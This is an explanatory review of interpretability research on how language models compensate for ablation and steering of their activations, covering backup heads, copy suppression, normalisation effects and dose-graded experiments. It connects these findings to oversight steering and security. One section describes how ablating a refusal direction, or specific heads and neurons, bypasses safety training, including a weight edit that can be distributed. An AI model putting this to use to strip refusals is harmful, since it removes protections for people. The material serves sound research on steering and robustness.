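# Do post-trained language models compensate for changes to their activations, and what follows for steering and security

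## What compensation means and how it is measured

A large language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it computes internal vectors called activations. Researchers can edit these vectors while the model runs, for example by deleting the output of one part or adding a vector that stands for some concept, to see how the text changes. Often the behaviour changes less than they would expect from the edit. Interpretability research, the study of how neural networks work inside, has several names for this, including self-repair, the Hydra effect, backup behaviour and steering resistance. The model may be responding to damage, as these names suggest, or it may already have had properties that reduce the edit's effect, or somebody may have trained it to withstand such edits. A further question is how much the effect depends on post-training,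 the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant.

Whether a model compensates matters to both its overseers and its attackers. An overseer, such as a developer's safety team, may steer a model to correct it or to test it, for example by suppressing its recognition that it is in a test. If the model offsets the edit, the overseer gets results from a model that was only partly changed. An attacker with a copy of the weights may want to delete whatever produces refusals, and the same offset then helps protect the model. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* that a model cannot tell a beneficial intervention from a hostile one. The cause of the compensation matters as well as the amount, because an overseer can measure a fixed offset once and allow for it with a stronger edit, whereas a reaction to the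 disturbance might grow with the edit or appear only for some edits.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part consists of several attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. The MLP part (for multilayer perceptron) is a small network of neurons that works on each token position separately. Both parts, as the Transformer Circuits Thread describes the design, read their input from the residual stream and add their result back to it. The residual stream is thus a running sum. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write it for layer l as

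z(l) = z(l−1) + a(l) + m(l),

where z is the residual stream, a the output of the attention heads and m the output of the MLP.

After the last layer, the model divides the residual stream vector by a measure of the vector's size (normalisation), and a final matrix converts the result into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. Because the residual stream is a sum, each logit is also a sum if the divisor is held fixed, and every head and MLP contributes a share. That share is the component's direct effect. A head can also affect the logits indirectly, by changing the input to later layers. Its total effect includes both the direct and indirect effects.

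Experimenters usually measure the difference between two logits, such as the logit of "Rome" minus that of "Paris" for the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer this difference to probabilities because components add to logits directly. Adding 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

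Developers first train a transformer to predict the next token in a very large body of text, which produces a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant through supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. Safety fine-tuning is the part of post-training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. If the base model already has a form of compensation, post-training did not create it, though post-training might still strengthen it.

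### Deleting, adding and projecting out

Ablation replaces a component's output with another value. That value is zero in zero ablation, the component's average output over a set of inputs in mean ablation, and its output on another input in resample ablation. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) notes that zero is an arbitrary choice. Zero ablation can also push a model's activations far outside their usual range. Mean and resample ablation keep activations closer to that range, but they remove only information that varies across the inputs. If every prompt in the set is in English, mean ablation preserves the information that the text is English.

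The three methods also disturb a model by different amounts, none of which the experimenter chooses. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) puts these amounts on one scale, using pairs of prompts that differ in a single respect, such as a true statement and a false version of it. On this scale, +1 is a neuron's natural value for the current prompt, −1 is its value for the other prompt in the pair, and 0 is the midpoint between them. Suppose a neuron takes the value 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, so the midpoint is 2. Zero ablation then puts the neuron at −2 on the true statement, well past its value for the false one. On the false statement, it puts the neuron at +2, which doubles the signal the experimenter meant to delete. Mean ablation puts the neuron near 0 on average, though not for every pair, and the result of resampling depends on the borrowed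 value.

Activation steering adds a vector to the activation h:

h′ = h + αv,

where v is the steering vector and α its strength. A common recipe for v, which Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, set out, takes the average activation on prompts that bring out a behaviour and subtracts the average on prompts that do not. Another source is a sparse autoencoder, a tool that decomposes activations into many learned directions (latents), a good number of which a person can interpret.

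Directional ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along one direction:

h′ = h − r(r·h),

where r has length 1 and r·h measures how much of h points along r. Take r = (1, 0). Directional ablation sends both (3, 4) and (1, 4) to (0, 4). Steering with v = r and α = −3 sends the former to (0, 4) as well, but the latter to (−2, 4), because it shifts every activation by the same amount, however much of the direction was there.

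The best-known use concerns the refusal direction r, which separates a model's average activations on harmful requests from those on harmless ones. Deleting it often suppresses refusal. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) gives an equivalent weight edit, which replaces every matrix W that writes to the residual stream with W − rrᵀW so that the model can never write along r. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) notes that the two versions belong to different threat models, since editing activations requires the attacker to intervene in the running model, while an attacker who edits the weights does so once and can pass on the altered copy. A constant offset such as αv cannot be folded into the weight matrices in this way because it does not depend on the activation, so it would need a separate bias term.

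These differences limit how a model could compensate. If an experimenter ablates one head or adds a vector at one layer, later layers can still restore the missing signal or counteract the added one. Directional ablation at every layer and token removes anything the layers write along r, so the behaviour can survive only through other directions.

### The arithmetic of self-repair

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) defines self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect. The same subtraction works for the logit difference between a correct answer and its rival.

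Suppose the correct answer leads by 5 logits and one head directly contributes 2 of them. If nothing later in the network depended on that head, ablating it would cut the lead to 3. Suppose the lead after ablation is instead 4.2. The lead fell by 0.8 while the head's direct effect fell by 2, so self-repair is −0.8 − (−2) = 1.2 logits, or 60% of the direct effect.

That figure depends on the replacement value. If a resampled activation contributes 0.3 logits to the correct answer, the direct effect falls by only 1.7, and the same lead of 4.2 implies self-repair of 0.9. The measure also suits late heads better than early ones. An early head may have a small direct effect but a large effect through later layers. Ablating it can then reduce the lead by more than the direct effect, which makes self-repair negative. Rushing and Nanda interpret this as downstream breakage.

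Even with a clean replacement, 60% does not show that anything reacted. At least three arrangements of the other components produce it:

| Other component | Head, intact → ablated | Other component, intact → ablated | Everything else | Lead, intact → ablated | Lead with the head at half strength |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always writes −0.6 times the head's contribution | 2 → 0 | −1.2 → 0 | 4.2 | 5 → 4.2 | 4.6 |
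| Writes more in proportion as the head writes less | 2 → 0 | 0 → 1.2 | 3 | 5 → 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Stays off until the head is nearly gone | 2 → 0 | 0 → 1.2 | 3 | 5 → 4.2 | 4.0 |

In the top row, the other component is a counterweight that opposes the head in the intact model and has nothing to oppose once the head is ablated. It follows the same rule before and after the ablation. A component switches on only in the bottom row. An experiment with a single ablation can't distinguish a switch from a straight-line response, because both fit its two points, the intact model and the ablated one. Holding the other component at its intact output doesn't distinguish them either, because the lead then drops to 3 in every row. That test shows where the repair happens but not how. The half-strength run distinguishes the switch from the mechanisms in the other two rows.

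Normalisation can increase the measured compensation even if no other head or neuron changes its output. If the ablation shrinks the residual stream, normalisation divides by a smaller number, so the remaining components contribute more to the logits. A divisor one tenth smaller turns the remaining 3 logits into 3.33. Rushing and Nanda report that they at first thought self-repair was intentional, until they found this side effect of normalisation.

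Steering experiments have no such subtraction. When researchers add a cookery vector to a model that is explaining probability, they have no figure for how far off topic the answer should go. They instead compare refusal rates or relevance scores across models, doses or training stages, so "less than expected" means less than in the model, dose or training stage they chose for comparison.

### Five explanations and how to tell them apart

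Redundancy is the simplest way a model can withstand an ablation without compensating for it. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) borrows an example from the philosophy of causation in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle at the same moment. If one rock is taken away, the bottle still breaks, though Billy's throw is the same with or without Suzy's. Two neurons can be redundant in this way when either is enough to drive a later unit to its ceiling. Ablating both does more damage than the two separate ablations added together. Yet when only one is ablated, the other's output doesn't change, so freezing it at its intact value has no effect. A weaker form of tolerance requires no second cause, only a large enough lead for the right answer. In the example above, if the lead fell from 5 to 3, there would be zero self-repair, but the model would still answer correctly,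 and a study that scored only the final answer would find no harm from the ablation.

Mueller separates this from preemption, where Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's would have had the same effect if hers had not. The standard example of preemption in language models is backup heads, which take over a task when the usual heads are removed. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) look for backup heads by ablating each candidate twice, once with the primary heads in place and once with them removed, and ranking candidates by how much the damage grows. The damage also grows when heads are simply redundant, but a backup head's own output rises after the primary heads are ablated, so freezing that output prevents the repair. This still leaves open whether the output rises by a fixed rule or by a switch.

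A standing response is a fixed dependence of later components on earlier ones that was there before anyone intervened. Counterweights and normalisation are both of this kind. The evidence for it is a graded experiment: weaken the signal in steps and see whether the later unit changes in proportion. Ahmad and colleagues express this as a straight line,

E = own + γλ,

where E is what the later unit contributes to the answer, λ the dose, "own" the part that does not depend on the dose, and γ the slope. A negative γ offsets the loss. If a line fitted to some doses predicts the others, there is little left for a reaction to explain. To check for normalisation, an experimenter can hold the divisor at its intact value and repeat the ablation.

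Active compensation is the strongest claim and needs the most evidence. McGrath and colleagues give a two-line model of what it requires. Let the output be y = x + f, where x is what an early component writes, f is what a later part adds, and u is what the early component should write. If f = −x, the later part erases the earlier one, and deleting x changes nothing because the sum was already zero. For true self-repair, f must be 0 when x equals u, and u otherwise. The later part must therefore get u by some other route and respond to the mismatch between u and x. The weights are the same with and without the edit, so every response is fixed in one sense, but dependence on the mismatch would distinguish active compensation. This dependence should appear as a jump that the standing response does not predict, or as a response to an artificial edit that is absent when an ordinary prompt makes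 the same signal just as weak. A bend in the response curve is weak evidence if it appears only at extreme doses, because ablation can produce combinations of activations that no input would produce, and units may saturate there for reasons unrelated to compensation.

A model can also recover by reading its own text. Each token it writes becomes part of its input, so a steered model that has drifted off topic can correct the drift from the text alone, without any access to the edit to its activations. The control is to copy the off-topic opening into an unsteered run of the same model. If that run also restarts ("wait, that's not right"), the text was enough to cause the restart. Measuring only the next token rules this out, because the model has not yet written anything to read.

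Trained robustness, unlike the other four, is defined by where the resistance came from, and it can work through any of them. Glass and colleagues mention two methods that block attacks on the refusal direction. One simulates the attack during training, and the other uses fine-tuning to spread out the refusal signal. A model that resists because of the second method has in effect acquired redundancy. Trained robustness can be measured by comparing checkpoints from before and after the protective training under the same edit at the same strength. Testing a different type of edit then shows how far the protection generalises. Comparing a base model with its post-trained version is harder to interpret, because post-training also creates or strengthens the behaviours that such edits target, and a stronger behaviour may survive the same edit without any compensation.

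## Experiments that remove attention heads and layers

Researchers discovered self-repair by accident while working out how a small language model completes one kind of sentence. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The task, which the paper calls indirect object identification (IOI), is to complete prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the correct next word is "Mary". Across 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 Small gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, with an average lead of 3.56 logits.

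### Backup heads in GPT-2 Small

Three heads, two in layer 9 and one in layer 10, make most of the direct contribution to the answer. At the last position of the prompt, they attend to the earlier names, mostly to "Mary", and copy what they attend to into the output. Wang and colleagues called them name movers. Heads in earlier layers reduce the name movers' attention to "John" by signalling that this name occurs twice.

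The team used mean ablation, averaging over sentences that mention three unrelated names, because an average over ordinary IOI sentences would have preserved the information that one of the names is a repeat. They then ablated all three name movers together to check that they hadn't overlooked any similar heads, and the lead fell by only 5%.

After the ablation, they ranked the remaining heads by direct effect to find which ones now produced the answer, and called the top eight backup name movers. In the intact model, four of the eight closely resemble name movers, two attend to both names equally and copy both, and two mostly copy "John", the wrong answer.

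Gong and colleagues reran the experiment in 2026. Removing the three name movers reduced the lead from 2.57 to 2.29 logits. The eight backups already contributed 0.57 logits directly in the intact model, and their direct contribution grew step by step as the experimenters removed more name movers, reaching 1.68 with all three gone. When the experimenters also held the backups at their outputs from the intact model, the lead fell by a further 0.57 logits. That is about half of the 1.11 logits the backups had gained, so other parts of the network probably made up the rest.

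The same study tested whether comparable damage elsewhere would also make the backup heads more important. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, Gong and colleagues kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, harm to the task and overall change to the output. After each removal, they ranked all other heads by how much their importance grew. A backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time when the name movers were removed, but only 40% of the time for the matched sets, which is no better than chance. The backups therefore depend on the name movers in particular, not on the amount of damage. Normalisation doesn't explain the backups' growth in importance either, since about 80% of it remained when the divisor was held at its value in the intact model.

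### Whole layers and the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues guessed that the cause was dropout, a training technique that sets random activations to zero. If so, self-repair would be robustness that the model learned by training with parts missing. But McGrath and colleagues found the same behaviour in a model trained without dropout or any method that skips layers, so dropout isn't necessary for self-repair, though it may have contributed in GPT-2.

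The researchers tested a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 prompts from Counterfact, a dataset of facts. One example is "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" (baseball). They resample-ablated one entire attention or MLP layer at a time, using 15 replacements per prompt because single ones gave noisy results. They then measured the logit of the token that the intact model ranked first.

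They estimated each layer's importance using direct logit attribution and ablation. Direct logit attribution measures a layer's direct effect on the logit by applying the model's final normalisation (with the divisor fixed) and final matrix to the layer's output. Ablation measures its total effect. Ablating a layer should reduce the logit by at least the layer's direct effect, because later layers also lose an input, but for most layers the reduction was smaller.

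Two changes downstream account for this. One is the Hydra effect, in which a later attention layer contributes more after an earlier one is ablated. When the experimenters ablated attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 compensated in this way, while the other attention layers hardly changed. The other change is in the late MLP layers, which lower the logit of the leading token in the intact model but lower it less when an ablation weakens that token. The attention response is larger for ablations of early layers, but by layer 23 of 32 almost all of the response comes from the MLPs, so most of the apparent repair there is reduced suppression of the token.

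In the middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logits. If a layer contributed 2 logits, ablating it would lower the logit by about 0.6. At layer 23, where the pattern was clearest, a linear fit on the layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variation in compensation across prompts. A counterweight would produce this linear relationship, but so would a component that restored whatever was missing, because more is missing on prompts where the layer contributed more. The fit therefore doesn't distinguish between the two mechanisms.

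Direct logit attribution has limits that affect every study in this line. It measures only what a component writes straight to the output at the position where the model predicts the next token. The heads that stop GPT-2's name movers from attending to "John" act through other heads, so the method misses most of their importance. The early layers of the Chinchilla model had large total effects and almost no direct effect. The method can also overstate a component's effect if a later layer reliably cancels part of what the component writes. A study that measures repair as a change in direct effects can therefore find components that put an answer back into the logits, but it may miss later layers that rebuild an intermediate result for other components to use. McGrath and colleagues left open whether layer 20 also rebuilt intermediate results.

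It is odd that models compensate for deleted layers, since nobody deletes layers in normal use. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training may occasionally break a component, which would give an advantage to networks that tolerate the damage. They did not test this. Work on one attention head soon suggested a more ordinary origin for part of the effect.

### Why removing a signal also removes its suppression

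Wang and colleagues had noticed two heads in GPT-2 Small that attend to the correct answer, "Mary", on IOI prompts and lower its logit. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains what these heads do on ordinary text, concentrating on L10H7 (layer 10, head 7). In the prompt "All's fair in love and", earlier components raise the logit of "love", since words that have occurred once in a text often occur again. L10H7 responds by attending to the earlier "love" and writing a vector that lowers its logit, so the correct word, "war", becomes more likely. This mechanism, called copy suppression, accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's output across a large sample of web text.

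On an IOI prompt, the sequence runs as follows:

1. The name movers write "Mary" into the residual stream.
2. The two negative heads, L10H7 and L11H10, match that prediction to the earlier "Mary" in the prompt and attend to it.
3. They subtract from the logit of "Mary", though not enough to change the answer.
4. An experimenter ablates the name movers, so the prediction that the negative heads respond to is mostly gone.
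5. The negative heads no longer single out "Mary", and they subtract less from its logit.

The answer loses the name movers' contribution but also the penalty that contribution had triggered, so the net loss is smaller than the direct effect. McDougall and colleagues checked the link between the fourth and fifth steps by replacing only the input that the negative heads receive from the name movers. The negative heads' preference for "Mary" over "John" almost disappeared, with the gap in attention shrinking to 0.08 for L10H7 and 0.0006 for L11H10.

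This sequence is the counterweight arrangement described earlier, and nothing in it switches on. The counterweight is also useful on ordinary text. Subtracting L10H7's direct effect changed GPT-2 Small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident in its predictions. A head that restrains confident copying lowers prediction error, so training could favour it even if no component ever failed. McDougall and colleagues list this as one of several theories of why the heads form and do not claim to have settled the question. They also found weaker copy suppression in Pythia, a family of open research models trained without dropout.

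Researchers measured each later head's share of self-repair on the indirect object identification (IOI) task. They computed how much the head contributed to the correct name's lead over the other name before and after the ablation, then divided the increase by the total net increase across all later components. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of this net increase, to which some heads can contribute negatively.

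McDougall and colleagues multiplied the weight matrices through which a name mover's output affects the attention of later heads, for 141 names. They found that when a name mover copies a name, the negative heads attend to that name more and the backup heads attend to it less. Ablating the name movers removes this suppression, so the backup heads attend to "Mary" and copy it. The weights already contain this dependence, but the signal that the backup heads respond to is not fully understood. Removing the "Mary" direction from the name movers' output barely changed most of the backup heads, so they must respond to something else in that output.

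### Single heads on ordinary text

IOI prompts and one-line facts are narrow tests, and removing a whole layer is a large change. Rushing and Nanda instead resample-ablated individual heads while the model predicted ordinary text. They began with Pythia-1B on a million tokens of The Pile, its training dataset, then repeated the measurement on other Pythia models, GPT-2 Small and Medium, and Llama-7B. Most heads contribute much on only a few tokens, so the main results use, for each head, the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest.

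Many heads in the later layers of all these models showed self-repair. The repair was incomplete, since removing a head still lowered the correct token's logit on average, and it varied so much that averages describe it poorly. Removing the same head might lower the logit by nearly the head's full direct effect on one token and by almost nothing on the next. On some tokens the compensation exceeded the loss, and the logit rose. For one head in Pythia-410M with a substantial direct effect, Rushing and Nanda found no clear relation between that effect and how much the logit fell after ablation. McGrath and colleagues had seen similar scatter when removing whole layers, and removing single heads, a gentler intervention, did not reduce it.

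**Normalisation.** The most surprising repair was in the last layer. In Pythia models the attention heads and the MLP of a layer run side by side on the same input, so nothing comes after the last heads except the final normalisation. Some of those heads showed self-repair anyway. For this simple case Rushing and Nanda derive

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE,

where logit is the correct token's original logit relative to the average token, ΔDE the change in the head's direct effect, and S and S′ the divisors before and after the ablation. If the divisor shrinks, S/S′ is greater than 1 and the first term returns some of the loss.

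Suppose the correct token's logit is 12, the head contributes 0.8 of it, the replacement contributes nothing, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 12 = 0.24 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.8) = −0.816. The logit falls by 0.576 instead of 0.8, so a change of about 2% in the divisor produces self-repair of 0.224 logits, or 28% of the direct effect. If the head had contributed only 0.2, the logit would rise by 0.24 − 0.204 = 0.036 after the ablation. The change in the divisor may therefore explain some of the apparent overcorrection.

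The divisor tends to shrink because components that predict the same token write in similar directions. Removing one shortens the residual stream, and a replacement from unrelated text is unlikely to point the same way and lengthen it again. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest, the divisor shrank in 91% of cases under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Choosing tokens by direct effect makes shrinkage more likely, since other components usually predict the correct token there too.

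Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation restores around 30% of an ablated head's direct effect, although elsewhere in the paper they describe the figure as a share of the self-repair. They computed the ratio for each token and capped it between 0 and 100%, because the uncapped ratios were too extreme to average. They warn that, with the caps, 30% could partly mean that normalisation restores more than the entire direct effect on 30% of tokens and little on the rest. They treat the figure as a sign that the mechanism matters, not as a precise quantity.

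**Anti-erasure neurons.** The other mechanism is the MLP layers' counterpart to copy suppression. In erasure, a neuron lowers the logit of a token that an earlier head has raised. If the head is removed and the neuron then lowers that logit less, the result is called anti-erasure. Rushing and Nanda ablated a head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M and, on each token where that layer repaired most, picked out the neuron that contributed most to the repair. That neuron typically lowered the correct token's logit before the ablation and lowered it less afterwards, even though the layer as a whole nearly always raised that logit.

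A few neurons can account for much of this repair. When Rushing and Nanda ablated a late head in Llama-7B, the top neuron in a layer of 11,008 made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. However, picking the largest of 11,008 fluctuating values will turn up a large one. They note that roughly 40% of the neurons in the last layer changed a little and that many of these changes cancelled out, so the top few can add up to more than the layer's entire repair. There doesn't seem to be a fixed set of neurons dedicated to repair, since the top neurons differ from prompt to prompt. In Pythia-160M, no single neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens they examined.

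Rushing and Nanda also offer a speculative explanation for the backup heads, the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, a transformer builds its prediction gradually, and several heads at different depths can perform the same task. The first head to receive the signal that a name needs copying copies it and, in effect, cancels the signal for the others. If an experimenter removes that head, the signal persists and a later head copies the name instead.

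Some evidence suggests that attention heads contribute less when their input already contains the result they would add. On general text, the "backup" heads of GPT-2 Small copy names even when no heads have been removed. They also copy names on indirect object identification (IOI) prompts if they are given the residual stream that the name mover heads normally receive. One head in GPT-2 Medium contributes less when its own output is added to its input, and the reduction is proportional to the amount added.

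Rushing and Nanda had the impression that models do not compensate for the removal of induction heads, which continue a sequence that occurred earlier in the text. But in eight models from six families, Gong and colleagues found heads that became more important after induction heads were removed. In all eight, adding these heads to the description of the circuit worked better than adding random heads. In three, however, adding the model's next-strongest induction heads worked at least as well, which looks more like several heads performing the same function than like dedicated backups.

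### Heads and neurons behind refusal

GPT-2, the Pythia models, Llama-7B and Chinchilla all show self-repair, and all are base models, so self-repair does not need post-training. These results don't establish whether it also protects behaviours that post-training creates, such as refusal. Ablation studies of refusal disagree even about whether removing a few heads affects refusal at all.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) reports that masking the few heads whose output points most strongly along the refusal direction is enough to bypass a model's safety training. *Attention Is Where You Attack* (2026) reports nearly the opposite for three chat models. Zeroing up to 20 safety-related heads turned at most one refusal into compliance in each model, out of 39 refusals for Mistral, 49 for LLaMA-3 and 50 for Gemma. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*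 (2026) removed each of the 336 heads of Qwen2.5-1.5B in turn, and the refusal rate did not change. Removing whole attention layers did reduce the refusal score to zero, but only because the outputs were gibberish and the automatic scorer looked for refusal phrases. Any study that scores refusal by keywords should therefore check that the outputs are coherent.

Self-repair could explain the null results, but so could redundancy among heads, a margin in favor of refusal so large that removing 20 heads doesn't change the response, or a ranking that picked the wrong heads. The refusal rate can't distinguish these explanations because it records only whether each response is a refusal. Deleting the refusal direction at every layer does work, which suggests that many components write along that direction and that enough signal remains when only a few are removed. The test that worked for GPT-2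 would help here. It would ablate the safety heads, hold the remaining heads at their outputs from the intact model, and measure whether the refusal rate then falls.

*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) identifies attention heads that suppress refusal in reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Ablating 3% of these heads cut the rate of harmful outputs to below 10%. The paper cites self-repair as one limit on what ablation alone can achieve.

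In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct search for backups, testing neurons in ten post-trained models that accept both images and text and have 2 to 32 billion parameters. They shortlisted neurons whose activity differed between harmful requests that the model refused and safe requests that it answered. They then set each candidate to its average value on safe requests and measured how far the probability of opening with a refusal phrase fell. After confirming a set of neurons, they held them at those averages and repeated the search, for three rounds in total.

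The first round found only 38 to 78% of the neurons eventually confirmed. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for example, successive rounds confirmed 76, 22 and 7 neurons. Li and colleagues interpret the neurons found later as backups that the first set had masked. Some may be, but each round tested only a fixed number of top-ranked candidates and excluded neurons already confirmed, so a neuron could first appear in round two because it was not tested in round one. Showing that a neuron is a backup would require measuring it before and after silencing the others, as Gong and colleagues did with heads.

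Ablating the full set, 48 to 130 neurons per model, lowered refusal by 9 to 33 percentage points on requests similar to those used in the search, and by 2 to 21 points on a different set. In most models, most refusals remained. In some models, the ablation mainly removed the standard refusal phrases without changing the decision to refuse. When refusal is measured by the first token, such a change of wording can look like a change of behaviour.

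### Limits of deletion

The studies of base models, by contrast, measure single tokens precisely, which rules out recovery through the text the model generates. But predicting a name or a sport is very different from writing a refusal several sentences long, and a 70% recovery in one logit is weak evidence about whether a whole answer would recover.

Deletion also tests a component at only one altered strength, and Rushing and Nanda think many cases of self-repair may be side effects of the unnatural states it creates. Gong and colleagues came closest to a graded test by removing name mover heads one after another, but each step still deleted an entire head. Ahmad and colleagues argue that even the backup behaviour on IOI is the release of a coupling already active in the intact model. Testing that claim requires reducing the signal gradually.

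## Experiments that vary the size of the disturbance

Ahmad and colleagues tested their claim by weakening a signal in steps, in four instruction-tuned models and in GPT-2 Small. At half strength, a unit that responds in proportion to the signal has made half its full change, while a unit that changes only when the signal is gone has not changed at all.

### A true-or-false task with an adjustable signal

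Ahmad and colleagues asked the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B whether a given statement was true or false. They took about 1,200 true facts from a public dataset and made a false partner for each by swapping one attribute for another of the same type. For each model, they kept only the pairs in which it judged both statements correctly, which left 478 to 598 pairs per model. They measured the verdict margin, the average logit of the words for the correct answer minus that of the words for the wrong one.

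In each model, one or two MLP neurons, which Ahmad and colleagues call the core, account for more than half of the verdict. Replacing the core's activations with those from the partner statement removed 53 to 57% of the total margin, but on average the remaining margin was still in the direction of the right answer.

The dose λ is the scale described earlier, here applied to the core:

core value = m + λ(a − a′)/2,

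where a is the core neuron's natural value on the current statement, a′ its value on the partner, and m the midpoint. As before, λ = +1 leaves the core intact and λ = −1 inverts its signal. The experimenters used eight doses from +1 down to −7. Doses beyond −1 push the core past any value that either statement produces.

At each dose they measured how much a later unit contributed to the verdict:

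1. Set the core to dose λ and run the model on both statements.
2. Copy the later unit's activation from the partner's run into the run on the original statement.
3. Record how far the margin falls. A fall of 1 logit means that the unit was contributing +1, and a rise of 1 logit means that it was contributing −1.

The result is the contribution E in the straight-line law introduced earlier, E(λ) = own + γλ. Take an invented unit with own = −0.5 and γ = −1.5:

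| Dose λ | +1 (intact) | +½ | 0 (signal removed) | −½ | −1 (inverted) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unit that follows the line | −2.0 | −1.25 | −0.5 | +0.25 | +1.0 |
| Switch that turns on once the signal is gone | −2.0 | −2.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

In the intact model, this unit lowers the margin by 2.0 logits, with 1.5 coming from the core's signal and 0.5 from elsewhere. When the signal is removed, the unit lowers the margin by only 0.5. A deletion study would therefore measure 1.5 logits of repair, even though the unit's response rule did not change and no additional mechanism switched on. If the experimenter inverts the signal, the unit starts to support the correct answer instead of opposing it.

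Ahmad and colleagues call a unit with a negative slope a counterweight and a unit with a positive slope, which passes the core's signal on, a relay. A counterweight's slope doesn't show whether the unit suppresses the answer less or supports it more as the core's signal weakens. A unit whose output goes from −1.2 to 0 as the signal disappears has the same slope as one whose output goes from 0 to +1.2. They differ only in own, the part of the output that doesn't depend on the core. One attention direction in layer 22 of Mistral supports the verdict at every dose between +1 and −1, and slightly more as the core weakens. Other researchers might call it a backup, but under this law it is also a counterweight, because the part of its output that depends on the core opposes the core.

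Ordinary ablation produced very uneven doses on this scale. For statement pairs where the core neuron's two values are close together, mean ablation reached doses as large as 5.1 in either direction. Resampling from similar statements either leaves the signal nearly intact or inverts it, with roughly equal probability. Some of the token-to-token scatter that Rushing and Nanda found could come from uncontrolled variation in dose. However, Ahmad and colleagues did not test this on ordinary text, and a true-or-false task is not enough to support their claim that self-repair has a single mechanism.

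### How well the line fits

The experimenters chose the units from the weights before running any dose, to avoid picking units because they happened to respond. They selected units whose output raises or lowers the logits of words such as "true", "fake" and "wrong". Most were single neurons, and the rest were directions in the output of attention heads or MLPs. Of these units, 81 come after the core and can receive its signal, and 68 of those had a slope reliably different from zero.

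| Model | Units tested | Counterweights | Relays | Share of variance predicted at new doses | Rank correlation of weights with coupling strength |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | 20 | 18 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.56 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22 | 14 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16 | 9 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Mistral-7B | 23 | 11 | 8 | 0.65 | 0.73 |

The ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays applies only to units with this vocabulary. The count of 68 also doesn't show whether the responses are straight lines, since a bent or stepped response can have a nonzero slope too. Ahmad and colleagues tested the shape by fitting each line at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then running the model at +½ and −½ without refitting. The typical error at the new doses was 9% of a unit's full range.

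A sharp switch at one common dose would have produced much larger errors. But the new doses lie between the old ones, so any smooth curve through the fitted points would fit them well, and a curve with one bend did about six times better than the line on a standard measure of misfit. The bend is slight, and including it changes the slopes by only 0.6 to 2.5%. The response is therefore smooth and nearly straight on average. However, each point averages several hundred statement pairs, which could hide sharp switches in individual pairs. If a unit switched on at λ = 0.8 for some statements and at −0.3 for others, the average would still rise smoothly. Plotting the pairs separately would show whether this happens.

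The strength of compensation differs greatly between models. With the core inverted, replacing the strongest counterweight's value with its value from the partner statement removed 31% of Gemma's remaining margin on true statements, but only 1.7% of Llama's. In Llama, the law therefore describes the shape of very small effects. In Qwen, the strongest counterweight still lowered the margin at that dose, though less than at smaller doses.

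**Prediction from the weights.** If the coupling exists before anyone intervenes, the weights should contain some trace of it. Ahmad and colleagues compared the direction in which the core writes with the directions from which each later unit reads. Closer alignment went with stronger coupling in all four models. Alignment predicts only how units rank by coupling strength, not the size of the slope or whether a unit is a counterweight or a relay. It also predicts a unit's contribution in the intact model about equally well. The result is weaker evidence against a switch than it seems, because a unit that switched on when the core failed would also have to read from the core.

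**Normalisation.** The team checked three counterweights, one each in Llama, Gemma and Qwen. Changes in the final normalisation's divisor could explain at most 4.5% of the change in their contributions, which went from negative to positive. Dividing by a different positive number can change a contribution's size but not its sign. This result is consistent with Rushing and Nanda's larger estimate for deletion, because inverting a signal replaces it with another and can even make the residual stream longer. Deletion experiments still need to control for normalisation.

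Gemma, Qwen and Mistral each have two core neurons. In Mistral, disturbing both at a low dose moved the counterweights by more than the sum of the two separate effects, which would not happen if the counterweights responded linearly and independently to each neuron. Ahmad and colleagues attribute the excess to the undisturbed core neuron, which still carries part of the signal when only the other is disturbed. Gemma did not show this excess. Inverting both of its neurons moved the counterweights by an average of 0.43 logits, slightly less than the 0.47 that the separate effects add up to.

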